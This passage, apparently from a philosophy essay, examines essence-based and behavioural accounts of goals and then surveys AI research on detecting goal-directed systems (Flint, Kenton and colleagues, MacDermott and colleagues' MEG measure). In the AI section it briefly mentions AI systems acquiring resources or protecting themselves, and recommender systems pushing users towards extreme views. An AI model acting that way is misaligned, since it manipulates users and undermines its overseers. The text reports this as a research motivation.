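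He also admits that specific indifference doesn't strictly entail that natural kinds have essences. Someone could accept that salt is directed at dissolving but deny that it has to be soluble to be salt. Even people who believe in essences agree that some powers are accidental, such as a person's power to lift a certain weight. Oderberg thinks it would be strange to accept directedness but not essences, because how a thing behaves seems as important to its identity as how it is built. But the essence-based account requires more than directedness, because the tendency has to follow from what the thing is.

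The closest published relative of the essence-based account is in Paolini Paoletti (2023), in *The good and the powers*. He defines a "strongly teleological" power of a thing as one that meets three conditions:

1. The power is basic, which means that nothing else guarantees its activation, though it may need suitable background conditions.
2. The power is essential to the thing.
3. At least some of the thing's other powers depend on this one for their own activation.

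The manifestations of such powers are the thing's goals. Paolini Paoletti's example is Socrates' power to live in accordance with reason, which is part of what Socrates is and activates other powers, such as his power to inquire into the truth. A thing normally has its essential goals because of its kind, so Socrates has this one because he is human. The theory also allows for essential goals unique to one individual. Socrates may also aim to build a big house, but achieving this wouldn't make him a good human being, because building houses isn't an essential goal of humans. The essence-based account is therefore more plausible for the goals a thing has as a member of its kind than for every goal it adopts.

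Paolini Paoletti's conditions are much stricter than Oderberg's. If putting salt in water guarantees that it dissolves, then solubility isn't a basic power, and dissolving isn't a goal of salt. But if warmth and moisture guarantee that a healthy acorn sprouts, the first condition excludes the acorn as well. That condition also seems to conflict with determinism, because it doesn't allow earlier events and the laws of nature to guarantee that a basic power is activated. One of Paolini Paoletti's responses is to relax the first condition for some things, so that other things may activate the power as long as no other power or condition of its bearer does. That would readmit the acorn, but also salt, unless the condition about governing other powers excludes it.

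### The argument from failure and defect

The case for preferring essence to robustness rests on what can change while a goal stays the same:

1. Whether a thing would reach or keep an end-state depends partly on its surroundings and its present condition.
2. New surroundings can make an end-state robust without making it a goal, and can make a goal unreachable without removing it.
3. Damage can stop a thing from reaching its goal without giving it a new one.
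4. What a thing is stays the same when its surroundings change, and also through any damage that it survives.
5. So if goals follow from what a thing is, they will stay the same in the cases described in (2) and (3), where robustness does not.

The conclusion is that goals depend on essence, not on robustness. Premise (1) is hard to deny. A defender of (2) can cite the stick, whose position becomes robust when it reaches the rock, and Ehring's bird of prey, which keeps trying to kill even where confusing shadows make it miss. Field theorists such as McShea and Babcock would reject the first half of (2), because they think a thing's surroundings can give it a goal.

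The essence-based account has its clearest advantage on premise (3). It holds that an animal whose diseased organs keep its blood at a harmful concentration still has the goal that belongs to its kind and is failing to reach it, not succeeding at a new one. The same idea explains why a stunted oak is defective but a pebble of the same height isn't, since being an oak sets the standard for the tree. In the theories of goodness that Paolini Paoletti defends, a good member of a kind either fulfils its essential goals or is disposed to fulfil them. Because he distinguishes the two, a healthy seedling that dies in a drought can count as well disposed even though it never grew up.

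Premise (4) is true almost by definition, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the thing keeps its *tendency* as well as its identity. Suppose a spider hatches without silk glands. If tending to spin webs is essential to spiders, then either this animal somehow tends to spin webs or it isn't a spider. Paolini Paoletti can reply that tendencies come in degrees. He assigns each tendency a degree of activation between 0 and 1, which can change over time and grounds the probability that its bearer will activate the tendency. This reply works well for a spider that seldom spins or a person who seldom follows reason. It is less convincing for the spider without silk glands, because the degree must be above 0 even though nothing the animal could do would produce a web.

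A defender could say instead that spiders tend to spin webs *when they develop normally*, and that this animal hasn't. But "normally" needs an explanation. If normal development is whatever fulfils a spider's goals, the explanation is circular. If it is the most common kind of development, the account has the same difficulty with unfavourable conditions as the counterfactual account.

The argument also compares essence only with robustness. Etiological theories can also explain failure by appeal to history, and organisational theories can do so by appeal to self-maintenance. Failure and defect are therefore reasons to look beyond present performance, but they don't by themselves favour essence over these alternatives.

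Whether this proposal works depends on what essences are like. If the form of an oak is its end, as Aristotle thought, explaining the oak's goal by its essence explains one teleological notion by another. Many Aristotelians would accept this, because they weren't trying to define goals in other terms, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to separate the falcon from the marble without relying on purpose. If an essence is instead something that scientists describe without mentioning purposes, as when they say that water is H₂O, the explanation is no longer circular. But the chemistry of salt explains its tendency to dissolve at least as well as the biology of an oak explains its growth, so salt would have a goal too. Oderberg and Feser accept that conclusion.

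### Bees, spiders and the concept of an essence

Psychologists have studied which of these two kinds of essence ordinary people have in mind. Many hold that people believe the members of a category, such as skunks, share a hidden essence, usually without knowing what it is. On one view, scientific discoveries can fill in the missing detail. Rose and Nichols proposed that people fill it in with a purpose, or *telos*.

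In a pilot study, Rose and Nichols asked people for the "true purpose" of bees and of spiders. For bees, 82% mentioned making honey, pollinating flowers or both. For spiders, 77% mentioned spinning webs, catching and eating insects, or both. In five further studies, participants read about scientists who did something strange to a bee. Each participant read one of two endings, in which the animal either only pollinated flowers and made honey or only spun webs, caught insects and ate them. Participants then rated the animal from 1 (definitely a bee) to 7 (definitely a spider). The table gives the average ratings after Rose and Nichols excluded people who failed a comprehension check.

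| Study | What happened to the bee | Participants | Bee's purpose kept | Spider's purpose acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery made it look like a spider | 229 | 2.57 | 5.73 |
| 2 | A spider's insides replaced its own | 230 | 1.97 | 5.00 |
| 3 | It grew up in a cage full of spiders | 226 | 1.48 | 4.52 |
| 4 | The surgery of study 1, on a queen bee | 320 | 2.63 | 5.34 |
| 5 | The surgery of study 1 | 118 | 3.03 | 4.97 |

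The ending moved the average across the midpoint of 4 every time. In study 2, people tended to call an animal with a spider's insides a bee if it still made honey. In study 3, the effect was weaker for a newborn bee that took up web-spinning. The average was only about half a point above the midpoint, and individual answers varied widely.

These results might show only that people classify animals by what they do, because the stories always changed the behaviour and the purpose together. Rose and Nichols acknowledge this problem, and Study 4 was partly an attempt to answer it. After rating the altered queen, participants read that either a bee or a spider had fertilised her eggs, and they predicted what would hatch, again on a scale from 1 (bees) to 7 (spiders). When the father was a bee, the average was 2.10 if the queen had kept her purpose and 3.41 if she had acquired a spider's. When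 the father was a spider, the averages were 3.51 and 4.51.

Rose and Nichols argue that behaviour can't explain these predictions, because unhatched eggs don't do anything. But the mother's behaviour could explain them. Participants may have decided from her web-spinning that she was now a spider and expected her young to resemble her. The shift was also modest, since people still leaned towards expecting bees when the father was a bee, whatever the mother did. A better test would describe a spider that has the usual purpose but can't spin because somebody prevents it. Rose and Nichols think people would still call it a spider, as Aristotle's view implies, but they didn't run that experiment.

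In Study 5, participants rated how far they agreed that the altered animal no longer had "the true essence of the original bee". The average rating was 5.57 out of 7 when the animal had lost the bee's purpose and 3.38 when it had kept it. Once Rose and Nichols included these ratings in the analysis, the standardised effect of the story's ending on classification shrank from 0.46 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). They conclude that judgments about essence produce judgments about kinds. But they manipulated only the ending, so the data also fit the reverse order, in which people decide that the animal is now a spider and then infer that it has lost the essence of a bee.

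The studies bear on the concept of a goal, which matters because the liberality objection depends on what people are willing to call a goal. If people already connect a thing's purpose with what it is, that may explain why they deny that a stick has the goal of staying pinned. But participants inferred what the animal was from its purpose, whereas the essence-based account explains a thing's goals by what it is. The results show that people associate a thing's purpose with what it is, but not that they think goals follow from essences.

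These findings are much weaker evidence about what goals really are. Rose and Nichols cite other research in which children said that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them, and educated adults agreed that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Even professional physicists sometimes endorse such explanations. If people find purposes in rocks and the sun as well as in spiders, their finding a purpose in something is little reason to think it has one. Similarly, even if most people who read about a newborn bee choose a number above 4, their answers don't make it a spider.

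## Testing the essence proposal on hard cases

If a thing's goals are the outcomes it tends towards because of what it is, even an atomic nucleus may have goals. A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons and eight neutrons, which is an unstable combination. Eventually one of the neutrons turns into a proton, and the nucleus becomes nitrogen. The half-life is about 5,730 years, so about one nucleus in a thousand remains after 57,300 years. Heat, pressure and chemical surroundings have almost no effect on this rate. The tendency comes from what the nucleus is, so the essence-based account seems to imply that carbon-14 has the goal of becoming nitrogen.

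### Decay and death

Oderberg (2014), in *Being and goodness*, discusses radioactive decay while defending a different claim, the medieval principle that everything real is good. He calls a thing's natural tendencies its "appetites", without implying that it wants or tries to do anything, and says that a thing is good to the extent that it fulfils one. He also holds that everything that lasts tends to go on existing. Decay looks like a counterexample, but Oderberg replies that an object that decays can still have a tendency to continue. Even if he is right, the nucleus also tends to decay, and that tendency would still be a goal on the essence-based account.

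A defender of the essence proposal could accept this result. Oderberg already counts the burning out of stars and the six branches of snowflakes among natural appetites, so the decay of carbon-14 would be one more. In a separate chapter on lifeless things, he warns against treating their ends as the same kind as those of organisms, a mistake he thinks did much to turn people against teleology. The defender can therefore say that carbon-14 has an end only in the sense that applies to lifeless things. But then the defender also has to explain in what sense falcons have ends, and essence can't be the whole explanation, because nuclei and falcons both have essential tendencies.

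Living things raise a similar problem. If animals age and die because of what they are, the proposal would make death one of their goals. In *Physics*, Aristotle calls a poet's remark about a man, that "he has the end for the sake of which he was born", absurd. He says that a last stage is an end only if it is the best one.

A defender could exclude death without mentioning what is best. On the definitional notion of essence, a falcon's death may come from the way complicated bodies of any kind wear out, not from what a falcon is. Some species of hydra, a small freshwater animal, show no measurable ageing in the laboratory, so ageing doesn't seem to be part of what it is to be an animal. The nucleus is harder to exclude this way because its instability comes from its own make-up.

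Aristotle's restriction would exclude decay if becoming nitrogen neither completes the nucleus nor does it any good. But if a thing is good to the extent that it fulfils its tendencies, as Oderberg thinks, then decaying is good and the restriction excludes nothing. Paolini Paoletti, who identifies a thing's goals with its essential tendencies, faces a similar choice. On the view he prefers, all of these tendencies make their bearers good, and their goodness may just be their directedness. On the alternative view, only some of them do, so goodness could separate some tendencies from others, but that difference would need explaining. Bedau's idea that only some things have interests does exclude the nucleus, but then it is interests rather than essences that distinguish falcons from nuclei.

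Kodaj rejects any general link between goals and goodness. He argues that people can think of human history as a march towards catastrophe, and that a man may set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason. The grass example has limited force against the essence-based account, because a defender could require goodness only of the goals that belong to a thing's nature, and counting grass is not part of anyone's nature.

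Paolini Paoletti's definition excludes radioactive decay without mentioning goodness. The decay of a carbon-14 nucleus meets two of his three conditions, since nothing triggers it and it is plausibly essential to the nucleus. But the third condition is that some of the thing's other powers depend on this one for their activation. The nucleus doesn't have to decay to attract electrons, so decay is not one of its goals.

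Kodaj doubts that such a condition has much to do with goals. He discusses an earlier version of the theory, from Paolini Paoletti's *Teleological Powers* (2021), on which a strongly teleological power activates all of a thing's other powers. Kodaj argues that an electron's basic power to repel other electrons would be no more goal-directed if the electron's other powers depended on it. If he is right, such an electron would be a counterexample, because Paolini Paoletti treats his conditions as both necessary and sufficient.

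### The redescription problem

A stick pinned against a rock in a river is still the same stick after someone lifts it out, so being pinned isn't essential to it. But a critic can define a "snag" as a whole made up of a stick, a rock and a current, which exists only while the current holds the stick against the rock. Lifting the stick out destroys the snag. Keeping the stick in place is part of what a snag is, so the essence-based account implies that doing so is the snag's goal.

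Critics can use the same method on any robust end-state. If a marble tends to return to the bottom of a bowl, they can speak of the marble-as-returning, which ceases to exist when somebody takes the marble out. Fine has defended the existence of things of this general kind, which he calls "qua objects". The essence-based account therefore needs to limit which things have essences that count, or it will include everything that the behavioural account wrongly included. Woodfield's objection about finer descriptions is similar. Kodaj replies to it that the start and the end need the same level of detail, but this doesn't help here because the snag and its end-state are already at the same level.

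A defender could say that only genuine unities have goals. Paolini Paoletti attributes powers to what Aristotelians call primary substances, and he suggests that a leg may have no goals because it is only part of a substance. But his examples of substances are Socrates, a dog and a desk, and it is hard to see why the parts of a desk form a unity if a stick, a rock and a current do not. If a unity is anything whose parts stay together, the snag is a unity for as long as it lasts. If the parts have to serve the good of the whole, the restriction assumes what the account was supposed to explain. If the parts have to produce and maintain one another, the snag is excluded, but self-maintenance becomes the important condition.

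Restricting the account to natural kinds avoids the circularity. Natural kinds are groupings that scientists rely on to explain and predict, such as the chemical elements, and we can recognise them without first knowing which things have goals. "Snag" is probably not one, though river scientists classify log jams, which also hold wood in place. Many natural kinds seem to have no goals, however, and this is the greater difficulty. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, notes that geologists describe the "life-cycle" of volcanoes, which form, become active, erupt and become extinct. She thinks it would be misleading to say that volcanoes form in order to erupt. Carbon-14 is also a natural kind, so the restriction solves the redescription problem but not the problem of decay.

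Kodaj requires that a goal-directed disposition not reduce to the properties of a thing's parts. This would also exclude the snag, since the properties of the stick, rock and water explain everything it does. But if physiologists can explain a falcon's hunting by its nerves and muscles, the requirement excludes the falcon as well. Kodaj accepts that the case for irreducible goals depends on arguments that organisms or minds are strongly emergent, and those arguments are controversial.

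### Goals that a thing acquires

The essence-based account also seems too narrow. Suppose a woman decides to cycle to Istanbul, a dog learns to carry its lead to the door to get a walk, and a crew redirects a missile from one ship to another. The woman, the dog and the missile remain what they were, but each now has a new goal.

A defender can reply that particular goals come from a general capacity that is essential. Paolini Paoletti develops this idea for Socrates' power to live in accordance with reason, whose only manifestation is being guided by reason. When Socrates talks with Plato, obeys the law or drinks in moderation, he activates other powers, at least partly because reason guides him. He may also have other motives, such as finding Plato funny. Paolini Paoletti denies that these actions are parts or versions of living by reason, because he thinks the general goal can explain them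 only if it is distinct from them.

The essence proposal explains how an action can depend on an essential power, but it doesn't identify the action's goal. Suppose Socrates walks across Athens to see Plato and wears out his sandals on the way. The walk depends on his being guided by reason, and it leads to both a conversation and worn sandals, but only the conversation is his goal. If Plato had been out, Socrates would have looked for him elsewhere, but if the sandals had held up, he wouldn't have kept walking to wear them out. These counterfactuals help distinguish the goal from the by-product in a way that facts about his essence don't.

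General capacities also fit many different goals. The capacity that leads one woman to cycle to Istanbul may lead her sister to stay at home and write a novel. A dog that learns from rewards could as easily have learned to ring a bell. Upbringing, training and chance explain these differences, but the essence-based definition excludes tendencies that come from a thing's circumstances. A defender can include these goals only by allowing them to follow from a thing's essence *together with* its present state and surroundings.

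But that change gives the marble a goal again. A lump of glass, because of what it is, tends to move downhill when nothing holds it. In a bowl, this general tendency and the shape of the surface together bring it to rest at one particular place, the bottom. Similarly, the missile's general tendency to steer towards whatever target its settings specify, together with its present settings, leads it to one particular ship. The defender could answer that the settings are inside the missile, while the bowl is outside the marble. But Capraru already distinguished internal adjustment from outside forces without appealing to essences.

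### Artefacts

A missile's essence is also unclear. If a missile is essentially something that people make to hit targets, its goal follows from its essence, but only because the definition already includes the maker's purpose. A device that came about by accident would then not be a missile, and this definition would give it no goal. If a missile's essence is its physical structure, the accidental device counts as a missile. But its structure makes it burn fuel as well as follow aircraft, and the structure alone doesn't show which of these is the goal.

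Paolini Paoletti suggests that an artefact's essential powers may be ones that its users activate. He uses this idea to answer Silverstein's 2016 objection that what makes a knife good depends on its users' needs and not only on its own function. Paolini Paoletti agrees that a knife works well partly because it meets somebody's need to cut. He also accepts that a missile that works well is good as a missile, and he attributes the badness to its users. An artefact's dependence on its users could explain why a missile's goal changes when its crew picks a new target.

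Moosavi separates artefacts from organisms by asking where explanations of their parts end. A carburettor mixes air and fuel so that the mixture will burn and move the car, but a complete explanation also has to include people who want to travel. A tiger runs fast to hunt, and hunts to eat and survive. This explanation can go in a circle because each of these goods also supports others in the tiger's life, and it never has to include the good of anything else.

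The accidental missile fits neither description, because it has no users and hitting its target does nothing to support its other activities. An essentialist could deny that it has a goal, despite its behavior.

### Species and individuals

Many philosophers of biology doubt that species have the kind of essence the account needs, which makes falcons a harder case than they look. Hunting seems to follow from being a falcon, but members of a species vary, and one species can evolve gradually into another. Elliott Sober argued in 1980 that variation is a more serious problem than gradual change, since chemical elements can also turn into one another, and this doesn't show that they lack essences. On Aristotle's model, each kind has a natural state, and its members depart from it only when something interferes. Modern genetics does not support this model. Plants with the same genes may grow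 tall in one soil and short in another, and nothing in their genes makes one height natural and the others the result of interference.

In 2008, Michael Devitt argued that species have essences: members of a species share underlying properties, largely genetic, that explain facts such as why Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos have two. Critics such as Marc Ereshefsky replied that biologists assign organisms to species by relations such as ancestry and interbreeding. If they are right, being a falcon consists at least partly in having certain ancestors, and a tendency to hunt doesn't follow from ancestry alone. The essence-based account could then fail to show that the falcon has a goal, though the falcon is the standard example of something that has one.

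The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson proposed judging what is good or defective in an organism by a standard for its species that allows for variation. In Moosavi's account, the standard comes from general statements about the species' characteristic way of life, such as "the bobcat has four legs". That statement can be true even if most bobcats have lost a leg, and it implies that a three-legged bobcat is defective. A species' characteristics must also serve one another in ways that are good for the animal, which is why the theory doesn't apply to volcanoes.

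Moosavi's objection is based on a real goat that the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It was born without forelegs, but it developed enlarged hind legs, a curved spine and an unusually large neck, and it learned to hop. It lived for a year before dying in an accident unrelated to its condition. By the standard for goats, its missing legs were a defect, and so was its curved spine, even though the spine helped it move. Foot and Thompson could treat two-legged goats as a separate group, but Moosavi argues that a characteristic way of life requires a pattern across several animals, and this goat may have been the only one of its kind.

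She therefore looks at what would be true of the individual animal. Roughly, having a feature *F* is a natural good for an organism *x* if and only if

1. if *x* had *F*, then *F* would be a means to one of *x*'s natural goods, and another of *x*'s natural goods would be a means to *F*; and
2. these relations would not depend on the good of anything other than *x*.

Moosavi takes her account of means and ends from the philosopher Denis Walsh. She compares a shopper who goes to the market and happens to notice sweet lemons with one who goes there to buy them. Both come home with lemons, but if a different shop had stocked them, only the second shopper would have gone there instead. Walsh holds that a means depends on its end in this way across a range of conditions.

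For the goat, having two legs was a natural good and having four was not, because the rest of its body worked towards hopping. A human duplicate made by lightning would also have natural goods, because its parts would work just as a human's do, and the same reasoning applies to a duplicate falcon. But the account has an odd result for badly damaged animals. Night vision is still a good for a tiger with injured eyes if other parts of its visual system contribute to seeing in the dark. Moosavi accepts that if all of those parts were missing, night vision would no longer be a good for that tiger. So a partial injury makes the tiger defective in this respect, but losing the whole system does not.

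Moosavi doesn't offer her theory as a definition of goals. She accepts that a damped pendulum behaves in the way Walsh describes, so this behaviour is at best necessary for having a purpose. She also has to assume some natural goods, such as survival, before she can identify others. An individual's modal properties can replace the standard for its species, but they don't show which end-states are goals unless we assume something about what is good for that individual.

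### Whether "essence" only relabels directedness

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A critic could object that saying falcons hunt because hunting is in their nature explains just as little.

The joke is not quite fair, because the claim implies that falcons will keep their tendency to hunt when their surroundings change.

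The charge is more serious if it concerns how anyone knows which tendencies are goals. Suppose a biologist describes a falcon by its genes and anatomy, without mentioning any ends. This helps explain why the falcon hunts, but also why it gives off heat and leaves droppings, so we need another condition to identify hunting as a goal. Now suppose the biologist describes the falcon as an animal whose way of life consists in hunting, feeding and raising young. This description does identify hunting as a goal, but only because the biologist has already decided which activities matter.

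### Requiring both robustness and essence

A test based on essence alone seems to count decay as pursuing a goal, and one based on robustness alone counts marbles settling, so a test that requires both might do better. On this combined test, *E* is a goal of *x* if and only if *x* would compensate for some range of disturbances to reach or keep *E*, and this tendency follows from what *x* is.

The table applies the combined test to several cases, assuming for the sake of argument that falcons, salt, nuclei, snags and stars have the relevant tendencies as part of their essence. The last column gives the verdict most people would probably reach.

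| Outcome | Compensation? | Essential? | Goal on the combined test? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble resting at the bottom of a bowl | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stick staying pinned | Yes | No | No | No |
| Salt dissolving | No | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon-14 decaying | No | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon catching prey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile hitting a newly chosen ship | Yes | No | No | Yes |
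| Woman reaching Istanbul by bicycle | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Snag keeping its stick in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Star keeping its core temperature steady | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined test excludes things without goals better than either part does alone. Salt and carbon-14 fail it because they make no adjustments when something threatens to prevent the outcome. Death doesn't count as an animal's goal either, since the animal's adjustments generally postpone it.

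But the combined test excludes anything that fails either requirement, so it misses the acquired goals of the missile and the cyclist. It also loses one of the best results of the essence-based account. If an animal's organs are too diseased to restore its blood to a healthy concentration in any conditions, the combined test implies that a healthy concentration is no longer the animal's goal.

Restricting the proposal to natural kinds would probably exclude the snag, but not the star. When fusion speeds up in the core of a star like the Sun, the core heats up and expands, which cools it and slows the fusion. When fusion slows, the core contracts and heats up again. The star compensates for these changes because of what it is, and stars are a natural kind.

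Oderberg could accept that the star has an end. Someone who disagrees has to add another condition, such as benefit or a history of selection, either of which would exclude the star. A self-maintenance condition is less likely to exclude it, because the process that keeps the star's core at a steady temperature also helps keep the star from collapsing.

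## Identifying goal-directed AI systems

Some computer programs also return to a steady state after a disturbance, as a star's core does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that AI researchers want to know which systems have goals because a system that pursues a goal competently may behave badly in situations its designers didn't anticipate, and because many different goals would give it a reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Most of the proposed tests develop the behavioural account or its counterfactual version, so they also have to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl.

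### Movement towards a small set of states

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a small target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This is close to the counterfactual schema, with the basin as the set *I* and the target set as *E*. Flint counts everything involved as part of the system, so when people build a house, the system includes the builders, the materials and the site. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because a small change in one ball's position changes where they all end up.

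Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller, by subtracting 0.001 times the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still reaches √2. Flint says the basin, the set of guesses that lead to √2, includes every number the computer can represent. The basin is actually smaller, because the program moves to −√2 if it starts from −1, and if it starts from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last.

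The marble passes Flint's test for the same reason it satisfies the schema. If the system is the marble and the bowl, then the basin is every position inside the rim, and the target set is the small area around the bottom, where the marble ends up even after a nudge.

Flint accepts this result and uses a ball in a valley as an example. He says the ball optimizes only weakly, because it copes with few kinds of disturbance. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The objection that his definition is too liberal doesn't refute Flint, because he isn't defining goals. He treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems, one that excludes trees.

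One of Flint's measures, retargetability, might help identify goal-directed systems. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. Flint offers retargetability as a way to compare systems, and it would not work as a definition of having a goal. For example, if a marble rolls down a track that forks at a finely balanced flap, a speck of dust can determine which of two cups it reaches. This system is easy to retarget, but the marble has no more of a goal than the one in the bowl.

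### Acting differently in a changed world

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule that links what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects. In their example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

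In a simple example of the test, a mouse stands between two squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Heading left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse pursuing the cheese will switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice starts sending the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time.

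Two further checks identify what the system is pursuing. The first tests whether the system values an outcome for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the outcome off from all its effects, and the system must still respond to changes in how the outcome comes about. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it values its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second check, the system must stop responding when its action no longer affects anything.

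To apply the test to the marble, treat the direction in which it starts to roll as its action:

1. A marble released on the right side of the bowl rolls left and reaches the bottom.
2. An experimenter installs a machine that reverses the consequences. It carries any marble that starts rolling left up to the right-hand rim, and places any marble that starts rolling right at the bottom.
3. However many trials follow, the marble still starts by rolling left, because the slope under it is the same.

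The marble fails because it doesn't adapt when its action has a different result. It does roll outwards if someone turns the bowl upside down, which could count as adapting, but the second check shows that this response doesn't depend on what rolling achieves. If someone always returned the marble to its starting place, rolling would make no difference to where it ends up, yet it would still roll outwards on the overturned bowl.

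The test excludes thermostats as well as marbles. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat is not an agent on their definition. They say that the thermostat *together with its creation process* is one, because designers who knew about the altered heater would have built the thermostat differently. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer learns.

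Kidneys would fail for the same reason as the thermostat. They would go on removing water even if that made the blood more watery. They would pass if natural selection were included as the process that created them, but the test would then resemble the etiological account. Including the creation process would also let through some marbles that the test had excluded. A toymaker who wants marbles to collect at one point would have shaped the bowl differently if marbles rolled uphill, so the marble, bowl and toymaker together pass.

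Language models are hard to place on either side of this distinction. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use them, but a model can still respond to new information in its instructions. If someone tells the model in its instructions that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other button without any retraining. The trained model would then meet the condition that the simpler learned policies fail.

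Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to systems that recommend online content. Such a system might push users towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a *model* of the user, to remove its incentive to change the actual user. But if engineers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By the counterfactual test, the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

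### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues found that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on an arbitrary modelling choice. The same mouse and cheese can be modelled with or without separate variables for how one thing depends on another, and the test finds an agent only when those variables are included. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than get a yes-or-no answer. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

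Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It compares two ways of predicting what a system does: supposing that the system is maximising the utility function, and guessing at random. Since an incompetent agent can still have a goal, the measure allows for every level of competence. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves that much utility on average. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

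π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β · E[*U* | *d′*, *s*]),

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an option, and E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of taking that option. The number β represents how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. If π is the system's actual policy and *n* is the number of options, then

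MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(*D* | *S*) − ln(1/*n*)].

With several decisions, the measure adds up the bracketed term for each of them.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the right direction a weight of 2 and the wrong one a weight of ½, so the predicted probability of the right direction is 2/2.5, or 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues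 note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

If the marble's options are rolling left and rolling right, and reaching the bottom has a utility of 1 and anything else −1, the utility function predicts its direction perfectly, because the marble always rolls towards the bottom. The marble therefore gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG gives it this score because it compares the utility function only with random guessing, and not with the formula for the marble's motion. An observer who knows that formula can't predict the marble's direction any better by supposing that it has a goal.

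A defender could say that physics leaves the marble only one option, so *n* = 1 and the score is ln 1 = 0. But the same reasoning would give a mouse a score of 0 if its nerves and muscles determine which way it goes. The defender needs a reason to count rolling uphill as impossible for the marble but going the other way as possible for the mouse.

A better repair would combine the two approaches. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under altered conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from spurious ones, though they leave this to future work. For the marble, the experimenter could mix ordinary trials with an equal number in which the machine reverses the consequences of rolling. The marble would still always roll downhill, but this would get it to the bottom only half the time. The best fit would then be β = 0 and the marble would score 0, whereas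 a mouse that learned to tell the two kinds of trial apart would still score 0.69. This repair has the same drawback as before, since a thermostat would also lose its score in trials with a reversed heater.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. As they replaced more of the agent's moves with random ones, its score for the task's own rewards fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.20 with 50% and 0.003 with 70%. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, but only 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. More policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched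 for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, instead of using the task's rewards, the average scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the full one.

The highest possible score also rises with the number of decisions and options, so the score is hard to read as a degree of goal-directedness. A dull task with many steps can produce a higher score than a mouse's single perfect choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that the result depends heavily on which variables are chosen. For instance, any policy without randomness is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, so scoring a language model by the text it produces would tell researchers little.

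### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise behavioural measures, such as MEG, and mechanistic measures, which look for goals inside a model.

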